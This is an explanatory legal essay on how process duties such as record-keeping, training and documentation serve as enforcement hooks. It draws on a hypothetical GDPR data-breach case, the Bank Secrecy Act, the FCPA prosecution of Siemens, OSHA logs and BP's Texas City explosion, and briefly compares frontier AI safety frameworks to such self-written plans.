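# How process obligations such as record-keeping, training and documentation are used to enforce technology law

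## What process obligations are and how they are used after a harm

Process obligations are legal duties to follow or document a procedure, such as keeping records, training staff, assessing risks or reporting incidents. A firm can breach one without causing harm, or comply and still cause harm. Substantive obligations are legal duties to prevent, or not to cause, a particular harm or wrong. Technology law relies heavily on process obligations in data protection, online platform regulation and, more recently, rules for the most capable AI models. Regulators seldom enforce these duties on their own, but after a harm, investigators often find them easier to use than the rule against the harm itself.

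US food-safety rules impose both process and substantive obligations on meat plants. A plant must write a plan that identifies where in its production contamination could occur and sets a limit for each of those points, such as a maximum temperature. It must also check the limits at stated intervals and keep records of the checks. These are process obligations, while the duty not to ship contaminated or spoiled food is substantive. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that a plant can break the rules either by having a deficient plan or by shipping such food.

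Coglianese and Lazer use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require a firm to write and follow its own risk-management plan. They argue that such rules work well where firms differ considerably and officials have trouble measuring the result directly. For example, an inspector who checks a carcass by sight and smell will probably miss microbes.

In stand-alone enforcement, an authority punishes a process breach without alleging any substantive harm. For example, an inspector on a routine visit to a sausage plant might find a week of blank temperature sheets and fine the plant, although nobody has fallen ill. A process obligation can also serve as a secondary enforcement hook (a "hook"), which officials seldom enforce alone but use once they are investigating a substantive harm. The plant's record-keeping duty would be a hook if nobody asked about the sheets until forty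 people who ate its sausages were in hospital, and the inspector then demanded the sheets, found the gaps and charged the plant over them.

### One data breach, five uses

An investigator can use a process obligation to bring a separate charge, provide evidence, shift the burden of proof, help set the penalty, and justify access to documents or continuing supervision. A single case can involve all five uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains rules for each.

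In a hypothetical case, an online pharmacy has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion. In September, attackers trick an employee into giving up a password and copy the prescription histories of 400,000 customers. The national data protection authority investigates and learns that the pharmacy never carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. It also learns that most customer-service staff had no security training.

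The GDPR lists large-scale processing of health data among the cases that require a DPIA. The authority can therefore charge the pharmacy with not having one, whatever it concludes about the security of the system. The maximum fine for this breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which here is €20 million. For a breach of the basic principle that personal data must be secure, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, which here is €40 million. If the authority proves both charges, the maximum total is still €40 million, because the GDPR caps the total for linked processing at the amount for the gravest infringement. The DPIA charge is therefore mainly useful as a fallback, since the authority can still seek a fine of up to €20 million if the security charge fails.

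Using process breaches as insurance has a drawback. Criminal lawyers speak of pretextual prosecution when prosecutors suspect a person of one crime and charge a separate, lesser one. In *Al Capone's Revenge*, Richman and Stuntz (2005) argue that society loses some deterrence and some control over prosecutors when the true crime goes unnamed. Likewise, if the only fine were for the missing DPIA, the customers would not learn whether bad security exposed their prescriptions. The missing DPIA would not answer that question either. In May 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a missing record of processing activities does not make the processing unlawful and does not in itself show an infringement of anyone's rights (judgment reproduced on the legal database BAILII). The judgment concerned records, not DPIAs, but the reasoning seems to carry over, since neither document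 is among the GDPR's conditions for lawful processing.

The authority can also use the records that the law requires as evidence. The GDPR obliges firms to document every personal data breach, including its effects and the remedial action taken, and the pharmacy kept this log properly. An entry from March records that an intruder opened one employee's account with a stolen password, and that management postponed the second login step the IT department proposed in response. This entry may be more useful to the authority than the DPIA charge, because it shows that the pharmacy knew of the weakness six months before the theft. The September entry records the hour at which staff discovered the theft, so the authority can check whether the pharmacy notified it within the 72-hour deadline.

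A firm with a worse log would have given the investigators less evidence, which gives firms an incentive to keep poor records. One legal response is the adverse inference, a conclusion that a court or authority draws against a party because it failed to keep a record or destroyed one.

Some of the pharmacy's customers sue for compensation. Under the GDPR's accountability principle (Article 5(2)), whoever controls the use of personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked tax agency, the CJEU held that a theft by outsiders does not on its own prove that security was inadequate. It also held that the organisation, not the person suing, has the burden of proof and must show that its security was appropriate. The court called this a rule of general application, so the pharmacy probably has the same burden before the authority.

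The missing DPIA also makes it harder for the pharmacy to defend its security measures. According to the same ruling, a court should first identify the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity, and then ask whether the measures matched them. A DPIA contains much the same analysis. Without one, the pharmacy has to use witnesses and old emails to reconstruct an assessment it should have written before it took its first order. A DPIA alone would not have been enough, because the judges told national courts to examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice.

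Training can affect the size of the fine. Under the GDPR, the authority considers the firm's degree of responsibility, taking into account the technical and organisational measures it had in place. The authority might reason that the attackers' trick worked because nobody had taught the staff to recognise it, and raise the fine from €8 million to €11 million. It can do this without bringing a separate charge over training. Other factors can help the firm, such as steps it took to limit the damage, its cooperation with the authority and whether it reported the infringement itself.

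Before it sets a fine, the authority has to find out what happened. Investigators often begin with a preservation demand, an official request to keep all material that may bear on the investigation. Under the GDPR, the authority can order a firm to provide any information it needs, and the firm must hand over its record of processing activities on request. That record lists the purposes of the processing, the kinds of data, the recipients and, where possible, the security measures, so it helps investigators decide what to ask for next. Firms have a reason to be candid, because the maximum fine is lower for having no record (€20 million for the pharmacy) than for refusing access (€40 million).

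When the case ends, the authority orders the pharmacy to complete a DPIA and train its staff within six months, and it audits the firm in each of the next three years. Ignoring such an order also falls under the higher ceiling for fines. The pharmacy now faces yearly checks and twice the previous maximum fine over a duty it had neglected for years at little risk.

Some of these details may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on simplifying the rules on data protection and incident reporting in a press release, *Digital rulebook*. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the final text still had to be negotiated.

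### Why process breaches are easy to prove and seldom pursued alone

The security charge against the pharmacy takes much more work to prove than the DPIA charge. The authority must establish what the risks were, what protection the technology of the time allowed and at what cost, and whether the pharmacy's choices were reasonable. Experts will disagree about all of this. Customers who want compensation must also have suffered damage, and the pharmacy can escape liability by proving that its failings did not cause that damage. For the DPIA charge, the authority must show that the pharmacy processed health data on a large scale and had no DPIA on a certain date. It does not have to show that a DPIA would have prevented the theft or that anyone suffered from its absence.

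Many process duties apply regardless of the firm's intent, but a GDPR fine requires fault. The CJEU held in *Case C-807/21* (2023) that an authority may fine a firm only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The threshold is low. It is met if the firm could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. The authority also need not show that management took part in the infringement or knew about it. A pharmacy with a billion euros in turnover would have trouble arguing that it could not have known about DPIAs.

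Easy proof also depends on the document being missing. If the pharmacy had produced a thin, four-page DPIA, the authority would have had to argue that it was inadequate, and that would soon have become an argument about security. Coglianese and Lazer see a similar difficulty in management-based regulation generally, where it is often unclear what counts as good management. Duties with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the firm notified within 72 hours, make the best separate charges, though vaguer duties may still produce useful evidence.

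Regulators don't always pursue these breaches, even though they are easy to prove, partly because staff are limited. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, compares front-line officials at the large US regulators to police on patrol, who decide when and how to enforce the law. An official with a full caseload will tend to put an actual injury ahead of a missing form. Some observers approve of this priority. The privacy think tank CIPL (2024) urged data protection authorities to focus their scarce resources on outcomes, and complained of too much attention to "tick-box" compliance with procedural requirements.

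Any penalty is also likely to be small if no harm has occurred. Several of the GDPR's factors for setting a fine, such as the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, carry little weight in such cases, and the authority may issue a reprimand instead of a fine for a minor infringement.

A missing DPIA also has no obvious victim to complain about it. Data protection authorities have to handle complaints, but people complain when they believe that somebody has misused their data, and hardly anyone outside the pharmacy could have known that it had no DPIA. The law required the pharmacy to report the theft, and the report led to an investigation and gave investigators a reason to ask for the DPIA.

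### What a hook is not

The same provision can be a hook in one case and the object of stand-alone enforcement in another. It is a hook when a suspected harm leads investigators to it. If the authority instead asked every online pharmacy in the country for its DPIA and fined those that had none, it would be enforcing the duty for its own sake. The distinction is not always clear, because an authority may start such a survey after one pharmacy has lost its customers' data. The other pharmacies then face stand-alone enforcement because of that breach.

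A charge for lying to investigators also resembles a hook, since it too can succeed when the main charge fails. But a firm commits that offence during the investigation and can avoid it by telling the truth, whereas the pharmacy's DPIA breach was complete before the attackers sent their first email, and later honesty will not undo it. If a manager wrote a DPIA in October and dated it to the previous year, the pharmacy would face both problems. Destroying records can also be both kinds of offence, because it can breach a duty to keep them and, after a preservation demand, amount to obstruction.

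### Frontier AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from such models, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them were voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies two legal regimes that now refer to frameworks. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that outside checks on whether developers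 follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. A framework is therefore much like the meat plant's hazard plan, in that the firm writes it and outsiders may not examine it closely until something has gone wrong. The question is whether investigators can then put it to the five uses, how developers and legislators would have to write frameworks to make that possible, and what this would cost.

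## Record-keeping charges in financial law, 1931 to 2008

US prosecutors were substituting easier charges for harder ones long before data protection laws existed. In October 1931 a federal jury in Chicago convicted the gangster Al Capone on three counts of evading income tax and two of failing to file a tax return, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Few witnesses would testify about the gang's killings, but tax investigators could show from gambling ledgers and Capone's lavish spending that he had a large income and had paid no tax on it. Only the two filing counts were process offences, because tax evasion is a substantive wrong and Capone did owe the money. The case still became a well-known example of substituting an easier charge, and Richman and Stuntz named their article on pretextual prosecution after it.

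Investigators had the ledgers only because police had seized them in a raid years earlier. In 1970 Congress passed a law meant to ensure that financial records would exist when investigators needed them.

### The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970

The Bank Secrecy Act limits secrecy. Its express purpose was to require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Act arose from two problems. Some of the larger banks had stopped photographing their customers' cheques, so investigators were losing a source of evidence, and Americans were hiding money in countries with strict bank secrecy.

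The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep records mainly as evidence, which is an unusual aim for a process obligation. A meat plant's temperature log, for example, is useful to an inspector, but its main purpose is to help the plant make safe food. Many banks had, however, already kept the same records for their own use before the Act.

The Act and its regulations imposed record-keeping and reporting duties. Banks had to record who held each account and keep copies of most cheques above $100 drawn on them. These records stayed at the bank, and investigators could obtain them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena or summons. Banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the tax authority, and anyone carrying more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border had to report it. The government received these reports without needing a judge's approval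 or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Act, mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. They argued that when the government forces a bank to copy its customers' cheques, the bank acts as a government agent and seizes the customers' papers.

The court rejected the challenge six to three. It reasoned that the bank was a party to the transactions it recorded, and that keeping a record discloses nothing to the government. The privilege against self-incrimination did not apply either, because corporations do not have it and depositors cannot invoke it when somebody else produces the evidence. The cost was also modest, as Bank of America had spent $392,000 complying with the copying rules in 1971, about 0.2% of its net income of more than $178 million.

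The court left open whether the $10,000 reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors claimed to have made a transaction that required one. It also called the ACLU's fears about exposure of its members premature. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, wrote that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Justice Douglas objected in dissent that earlier record-keeping laws had served to monitor the record-keeper or its business, whereas this one made banks "spy on their customers". A person's cheques reveal their doctors, creditors, political allies and religion, and he thought it absurd to call every citizen's cheques highly useful to criminal investigators. His objection is much weaker for records of a firm's own conduct, such as a hazard plan, than for records that are mainly about other people.

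In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investigators needed only a subpoena to obtain a depositor's bank records, without the closer judicial scrutiny of a search warrant. Congress has since broadened the Bank Secrecy Act's statement of purpose. A later version, published by govinfo, the US government's document service, adds risk assessments and counterterrorism intelligence work to the list of uses.

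### Watergate and the slush funds

The accounting rules that prosecutors later used against Siemens grew out of the Watergate scandal. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor's work led to charges against several companies and executives for making illegal political contributions with corporate money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, then began to ask how the companies had accounted for the money. The SEC (1976) told the Senate in its *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* that its staff had found false entries and secret "slush funds" outside the normal accounts, and that companies had used some of that money for questionable or illegal payments abroad. Ray Garrett, the SEC's chairman, later called the discoveries "the second half of Watergate, and by far the larger half", according to a book excerpt published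 by Bunk, a history website.

No US statute yet prohibited bribing a foreign official as such, so the SEC relied on its existing power to make companies disclose material facts to investors. By 10 May 1976 it had brought 14 cases, and every corporate defendant had accepted an injunction without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC also invited companies to investigate themselves, using people who had not taken part in the payments, and to publish the material facts. Participating companies had to give the SEC's enforcement staff access to the resulting report and its supporting documents. They received no immunity, but an enforcement action became less likely.

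Ninety-five companies had made disclosures by that spring, 89 of them in ordinary public filings and six in special reports that followed enforcement actions. Some companies only restated a policy against improper payments. Fifty of the 89 and four of the six reported payments to foreign officials. In 40 of the 89 and all of the six, at least one member of management had known of, approved or taken part in the questionable conduct.

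Most of the abuses also involved false or inadequate records. This did not surprise the SEC, because officials who make an illegal payment are unlikely to record it accurately. The SEC called this point central to the legislation it was proposing. A resulting Senate bill was to prohibit certain companies "from falsifying their books and records", according to its title as given in a timeline by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Congress eventually combined accounting rules with a ban on foreign bribery in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which President Carter signed on 19 December 1977.

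Under this combination, a company that records a bribe as a bribe creates a written admission that investigators can find, while a company that records it as something else commits an accounting violation.

### How the accounting provisions work

The accounting provisions apply to "issuers", broadly companies whose securities trade on US markets, including foreign companies with US listings. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, by the Department of Justice and the SEC, explains the two main duties.

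Under the books-and-records provision, an issuer must keep records that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" its transactions and its dealings with its assets. Reasonable detail means the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. Congress added this qualification to avoid requiring unrealistic precision, and it accepted that compliance costs were relevant.

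The internal-controls provision requires a company to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation and that only authorised people have access to assets. The controls must also give reasonable assurance that staff record transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of assets, and that the company compares its records with the assets it actually holds at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference. The law prescribes no particular controls, so each company designs its own. As with other management-based regulation, a false entry is usually easier to prove than an inadequate system.

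Suppose a sales manager at a listed company pays a consultant abroad $40,000 to pass to an official in charge of a tender, and the company records it as a consulting fee. To prove bribery, the government has to show that the manager acted corruptly, that the money was meant for a foreign official and that the aim was to win or keep business. It also has to show a link to the United States, such as the use of interstate commerce. Much of the evidence will be abroad, and neither the consultant nor the official has much reason to help.

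In a civil books-and-records case against the company, the SEC has to show that the company was an issuer and that the entry was false. If the consultant did no consulting, the entry was false whether the official took the money, refused it or never heard of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove corrupt intent, because the duty concerns the accuracy of the books. According to the guide, if a bribery case fails, for example for lack of interstate commerce, the company may still be liable for recording the payment inaccurately.

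The small size of a payment isn't a defence either. Securities law generally depends on whether information is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors, and $40,000 might be trivial to a company with revenue in the billions. The books-and-records provision has no such threshold. The SEC had moved in this direction in 1976, when it said that falsifying records to make a payment could require disclosure even if the payment itself would not.

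A parent company's books include those of the subsidiaries it consolidates, so a subsidiary's false entry can become the parent's violation. If the parent owns 50% or less of a business, it only has to make good-faith efforts to get that business to adopt proper controls. The guide describes a California company whose two Chinese joint ventures paid more than $400,000 in bribes over four years, using cash advances that staff booked as "business fees" or travel and entertainment. The payments took place entirely in China, but the US company paid $1.15 million in disgorgement (a surrender of profits) and a criminal penalty of $1.7 million.

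For a criminal charge, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully broke the accounting rules, for example by falsifying a record or circumventing the controls. An honest bookkeeping error could therefore support a civil case but not a criminal one. Prosecutors still don't have to prove that anybody received a bribe.

In bribery investigations, officials use the books-and-records provision mostly as a way to pursue the bribery itself. According to the guide, they have typically enforced it over large bribes, or over many small ones that formed a pattern. The accounting provisions are also the basis of most US cases over accounting fraud and misleading disclosure, in which the false accounts themselves harm investors.

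### Siemens

Siemens, a German engineering company with more than 400,000 employees, listed its shares in New York on 12 March 2001 and so became subject to the accounting provisions. In November 2006 prosecutors in Munich raided its offices and the homes of some employees. Siemens then reported possible FCPA violations to the US authorities and hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The *Department's Sentencing Memorandum*, which the Department of Justice filed in 2008, describes how Siemens staff booked bribes as consulting fees and supported them with false invoices and backdated sham contracts with consultants. Siemens had a "four eyes" rule that required two managers to authorise each payment, but the company let payments to third parties go through on one signature. Some managers signed approval forms on removable sticky notes so that nobody could later tell who had approved the money.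 The company also limited the number and scope of audits of payments to consultants.

Between the listing and 2007, Siemens paid out about $1.36 billion through these and similar channels. The department concluded that $805.5 million of this was intended wholly or partly as bribes. Its press release, *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty to Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Violations* (2008), states that the other $554.5 million or so went to unknown purposes, including about $341 million in direct payments to consultants. This remainder shows why accounting charges are useful. Prosecutors would have had great difficulty proving bribery because they could not say what the money had bought, but they could still attribute the payments to Siemens's knowing failure to apply its controls.

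On 15 December 2008 the parent company pleaded guilty to one internal-controls offence and one books-and-records offence. Its Argentine subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the books-and-records provision. The subsidiaries in Bangladesh and Venezuela pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate both that provision and the ban on bribery. The parent's fine was $448.5 million and each subsidiary's was $500,000. With the related settlements, the total exceeded $1.6 billion.

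| Authority | Basis of the case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice, 2008 | Accounting offences by the parent; conspiracy by three subsidiaries | $450 million in criminal fines |
| SEC, 2008 | Civil charges of bribery and accounting violations | $350 million in disgorgement |
| Munich prosecutor, 2008 | Failure to supervise officers and employees | €395 million (about $569 million) |
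| Munich prosecutor, 2007 | Corrupt payments by the telecommunications group | €201 million (about $287 million) |

The parent company had not pleaded guilty to bribery, but its fine depended heavily on the bribes. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the parties had to estimate the loss that the offences caused. They added the $805.5 million in corrupt payments to $38 million in profits from Iraqi contracts that Siemens companies had won with kickbacks under a United Nations programme, for a total of $843.5 million. The guidelines set a multiplier of 1.6 to 3.2, based on the company's size, its managers' involvement and its cooperation, which gave a range of $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion. The agreed fine was about a third of the minimum. The Department of Justice justified the reduction by citing Siemens's cooperation, its reforms, its help in investigating others and the sums it was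 paying elsewhere.

As part of that cooperation, Siemens's lawyers and accountants billed more than 1.5 million hours, held over 1,750 interviews and preserved more than 100 million documents. The company spent over $100 million on handling documents alone. The department said that it would have had extreme difficulty finding the foreign bank records and witnesses itself, and that the analysis was possible only because Siemens began preserving evidence immediately after the raids. Siemens also accepted an independent monitor to review and report on its controls for four years.

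### Why the parent company pleaded guilty to accounting offences

In the *Transcript of Press Conference Announcing Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008), a reporter asked why the government had not insisted on a bribery plea. Matthew Friedrich, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, declined to discuss individual charges and pointed to the company's cooperation and reforms. No full official explanation exists, but the documents suggest several reasons.

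Siemens sold trains, power plants and medical equipment to governments, so a bar on public contracts could have hurt it more than a fine. The sentencing memorandum lists this risk among the factors the department weighed, along with harm to innocent shareholders, pension holders and employees. *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites the authorities as saying that the plea allowed the company to remain eligible for many US contracts. The government obtained a record fine, a monitor and continued help against other suspects, without having to prove thousands of payments at trial.

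The need for a US link may also have influenced the charges. The memorandum describes corrupt payments "with a strong nexus to the U.S." by the subsidiaries in Venezuela and Bangladesh, the two that admitted conspiring to bribe. The Argentine subsidiary faced only an accounting charge, but the memorandum also calls many of its payments corrupt, and says that staff or agents approved some of them from the United States or that the money went into US bank accounts. A missing US link therefore does not fully explain the Argentine charge. It does not convincingly explain the parent's either, because the department's own charges named three Siemens units with offices in Florida, North Carolina and California as key players in the scheme (FCPA Professor, 2010). The SEC (2008) also charged the parent with bribery over its international operations, although a civil case has a lower standard of proof.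 I think the contracts are the likelier reason for the parent's plea.

The official totals make it hard to tell how common such substitutions were, because they do not separate bribery charges from accounting charges. Friedrich said the department had charged or resolved 17 FCPA cases from 2001 to 2004 and 42 from 2005 to 2008, an increase of about 150% (he said "more than 200 percent"). The SEC's enforcement director counted about three dozen cases in the previous three years. In the Siemens prosecution, all four companies admitted an accounting offence or a conspiracy to commit one, and two also admitted conspiring to bribe.

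Law firm publications give a rough picture of the wider practice. Troutman's *The U.S. Department of Justice Expands Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's Internal Controls Provision* reports that the SEC routinely added internal-controls charges to its civil cases, but that the Justice Department had never before brought a criminal one against a company. WilmerHale's *Siemens Agrees to Record-Setting $800 Million in FCPA Penalties* also called the criminal charge a first, though the firm was not neutral, having conducted part of Siemens's internal investigation.

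### Did the plea hide the bribery?

The blog FCPA Professor accepted that Siemens had not escaped liability, but objected that certain companies seemed to have become immune from bribery charges, which it argued weakens respect for the law. Richman and Stuntz make a similar complaint about pretextual prosecution. A country that bars bribers from public contracts might also reasonably expect prosecutors to bring bribery charges in the largest bribery scheme they have found.

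However, the authorities publicly disclosed the bribery behind Siemens's false entries. Siemens agreed that the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* were true. Friedrich told reporters that bribery had been "nothing less than standard operating procedure" at the company, and the SEC announced its own case under the headline *SEC Charges Siemens AG for Engaging in Worldwide Bribery* (2008).

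This reply answers the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about consequences. Siemens acknowledged the facts, but the parent company avoided a bribery conviction, which reduced the risk to its public contracts. The reply also depends on the kind of accounting offence. To prove that "consulting fees" was a false description, prosecutors had to explain what the payments were, so the charge made the bribery public. A charge over a missing document, such as the pharmacy's DPIA, doesn't require a similar explanation of the harm.

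## Injury logs, training records and hazard analyses in safety law, 1970 to 2017

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, the same year as the Bank Secrecy Act. Its general duty clause imposes a broad substantive obligation on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Act also allows the Department of Labor to require records. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces both duties through inspections and fines.

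### What employers have to write down

Employers with more than ten workers in most industries must log each work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, write a separate report on each case, and summarise the log once a year. Under the current rules, they must record each case within seven days and keep the log for five years. Compliance was uneven in the early decades. Seligman, Sieber and colleagues (1988) found that 75% of 4,185 companies kept a log. The share was 95% among companies with 500 or more employees and 60% among those with fewer than 100.

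OSHA's training requirements are spread across its rules for particular hazards. For example, employers must train workers before they handle asbestos or use certain respirators.

The process safety management standard of 1992, another example of management-based regulation, requires the most demanding paperwork. It covers refineries, chemical plants and other sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Congress told OSHA to write it after several disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. Under the standard, a team that includes engineers and operators must write a hazard analysis covering what could go wrong, which past incidents came close to disaster, what happens if the safeguards fail, and whether occupied buildings are too near the equipment. The employer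 must update the analysis at least every five years, deal with the team's recommendations promptly and document how it did so. It must also write operating procedures, review changes to the plant before making them, and record who was trained, when, and how it checked that they had understood.

If a pump seal fails at such a plant and burns two workers, an inspector who reads the log may find three earlier burns at the same pump, which suggests managers knew of the problem. If those burns appear in the plant's medical files but not in the log, the inspector can bring a separate charge for failing to record them.

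Employers often blame the injured worker. To escape liability on that ground, an employer must prove that it had a rule against what the worker did, taught workers the rule, looked for breaches and punished them, which is difficult without training records.

As with the pharmacy's DPIA, it is easier to charge the plant for a missing hazard analysis than for an inadequate one. If the team recommended a new seal four years ago and nobody fitted one, OSHA can charge the plant with ignoring the recommendation. OSHA can also use the analysis to support a charge under the general duty clause, which requires it to prove that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a practical remedy existed.

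### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour cloud it formed exploded. The explosion killed fifteen contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the stack and injured at least 170 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot impose fines, later found that BP had let people move into a trailer before completing the written safety review of the trailer's location.

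OSHA cited BP on 21 September 2005 after the explosion at its Texas City refinery, according to OSHA's *Top Enforcement Cases in History Based on Total Issued Penalty*. OSHA had to issue citations within six months of each violation, so it had two days left for any violation that ended with the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* reports more than 300 alleged violations in process safety management, maintenance, training, procedures and the siting of buildings. BP agreed to pay about $21.4 million but did not admit the violations.

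The settlement also put the refinery under supervision. According to EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion*, BP agreed to improve its safety training and to send OSHA its injury logs and process-safety incident reports every six months for three years. It also had to report every injury that caused an employee to miss a day of work. Before the explosion, OSHA would normally have seen the injury logs only during an inspection.

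BP had until 22 September 2009 to correct the hazards covered by the settlement. OSHA inspected again that year and on 30 October proposed further penalties of $87.43 million. OSHA attributed $56.7 million of this to BP's failure to make the corrections it had promised. The remaining $30.7 million was for 439 alleged wilful violations of the process safety standard, or $70,000 each, the legal maximum at the time. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) and *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* describe how most of these claims ended.

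| Citations issued | Basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | More than 300 alleged violations found after the explosion | $21.4 million |
| October 2009 | Failure to correct hazards covered by the 2005 settlement | $56.7 million proposed, $50.6 million agreed in 2010 |
| October 2009 | 439 alleged wilful violations of the process safety standard | $30.7 million proposed, $13.0 million agreed in 2012 for 409 of them |

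BP therefore agreed to pay more than twice as much for breaking its promises to OSHA as for the violations OSHA alleged after 15 people died. Like the order requiring the pharmacy to complete its DPIA, the settlement had turned neglected duties into specific commitments with a deadline.

In the criminal case, BP's US subsidiary admitted that it had lacked or ignored written procedures for maintaining equipment and restarting the unit safely. It pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act, which has its own accident-prevention rules, and paid a $50 million fine. Criminal penalties under workplace-safety law are much lighter. For a first offence, an employer whose wilful violation of a safety standard kills a worker faces at most six months in prison, the same maximum as for knowingly falsifying a required safety record.

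The Chemical Safety Board also criticised BP for treating the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. Rates of falls and cut hands are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. OSHA had itself once relied heavily on injury rates.

### When a low injury rate spared a plant

From late 1981, OSHA inspectors started planned safety inspections of factories by reading the injury log. They calculated how many injuries per 100 full-time workers per year had led to days off or restricted duties. If the rate was below the manufacturing average, they left without inspecting the factory floor. About half of OSHA's planned safety inspections in fiscal year 1984 ended this way, according to *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

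The policy let OSHA concentrate on plants that appeared dangerous, but it also gave employers a reason to leave injuries out of their logs. For example, a factory with 400 workers and 18 such injuries in a year would have a rate of 4.5, above the average of 4.2 that GAO used, and would get a full inspection. If the safety manager omitted two injuries, the rate would fall to 4.0 and the factory would avoid the full inspection.

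Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, tested whether employers responded to this incentive. Using government survey data for 1979 to 1985, they measured how reported injury rates changed after 1981 at high-hazard plants subject to the policy. They compared this with the change at similar plants in states that had not adopted the policy, and at plants in low-hazard industries, which it did not cover. A recession or a general improvement in safety would have affected all these groups, so the comparison should largely remove their effects. Ruser and Smith also limited the sample to 3,059 plants that had not been inspected, presumably to exclude the effect of an inspection.

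In four statistical models, reported rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants potentially subject to the policy, other things being equal. GAO reports the study's estimate of under-reporting as up to 7%, but doesn't explain why this is lower than 14%.

Concealment may not explain all of the fall. GAO notes that the researchers acknowledged some plants might have become safer because a low injury rate now brought a reward. The method also misses errors that were equally common in every group, such as those of employers who misunderstood the rules, so total under-recording was probably larger than the study's estimate. In 1987 OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reconstructed the logs of about 200 factories in Massachusetts and Missouri from medical files, compensation claims and interviews with workers, and found that employers had left out about a quarter of the injuries that led to lost or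 restricted workdays. Many of these omissions were probably mistakes, since 36% of employers had also recorded injuries they did not need to.

The logs still distinguished more dangerous factories from less dangerous ones, but only weakly. GAO examined 148 inspections made under a later rule that every tenth factory should get a full inspection, whatever its injury rate. Inspectors found at least one serious violation at 76% of the factories with average or higher rates, and at 60% of those with lower rates, which OSHA would previously have skipped.

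These results suggest that records become less reliable when good entries keep officials away. This also affects later investigations, because an inspector who arrives after an accident has to work from the same log. False entries were easy to charge once found, but finding them required reconstructing the log, which took an average of 40 hours per inspection, compared with 10 for a typical planned inspection. Ordinary inspections found record-keeping violations only 8% of the time, while the detailed audits found them at 75% of factories.

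OSHA began to rely less on the logs in 1986, and from March 1988 inspectors had to walk through the hazardous areas of every factory they visited. The Cato Institute (1991), which wanted to abolish OSHA's mandatory standards and fines, reported that worries about under-reporting had helped end the records check.

### Fines for each missing injury

Until 1983, OSHA generally treated all of an employer's missing injury-log entries as one violation and proposed a penalty of $100 or less, according to *Secretary of Labor v. Caterpillar, Inc.*, a decision by the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations. In 1986, OSHA began to cite the worst offenders separately for each missing entry, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per entry.

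The change followed a chemical leak in August 1985 at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which put six workers in hospital and affected about 135 residents. OSHA responded by inspecting the wider plant. On 1 April 1986, the Secretary of Labor announced proposed penalties of $1,377,700, then the largest in OSHA's history (Brock, 1986, *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock*).

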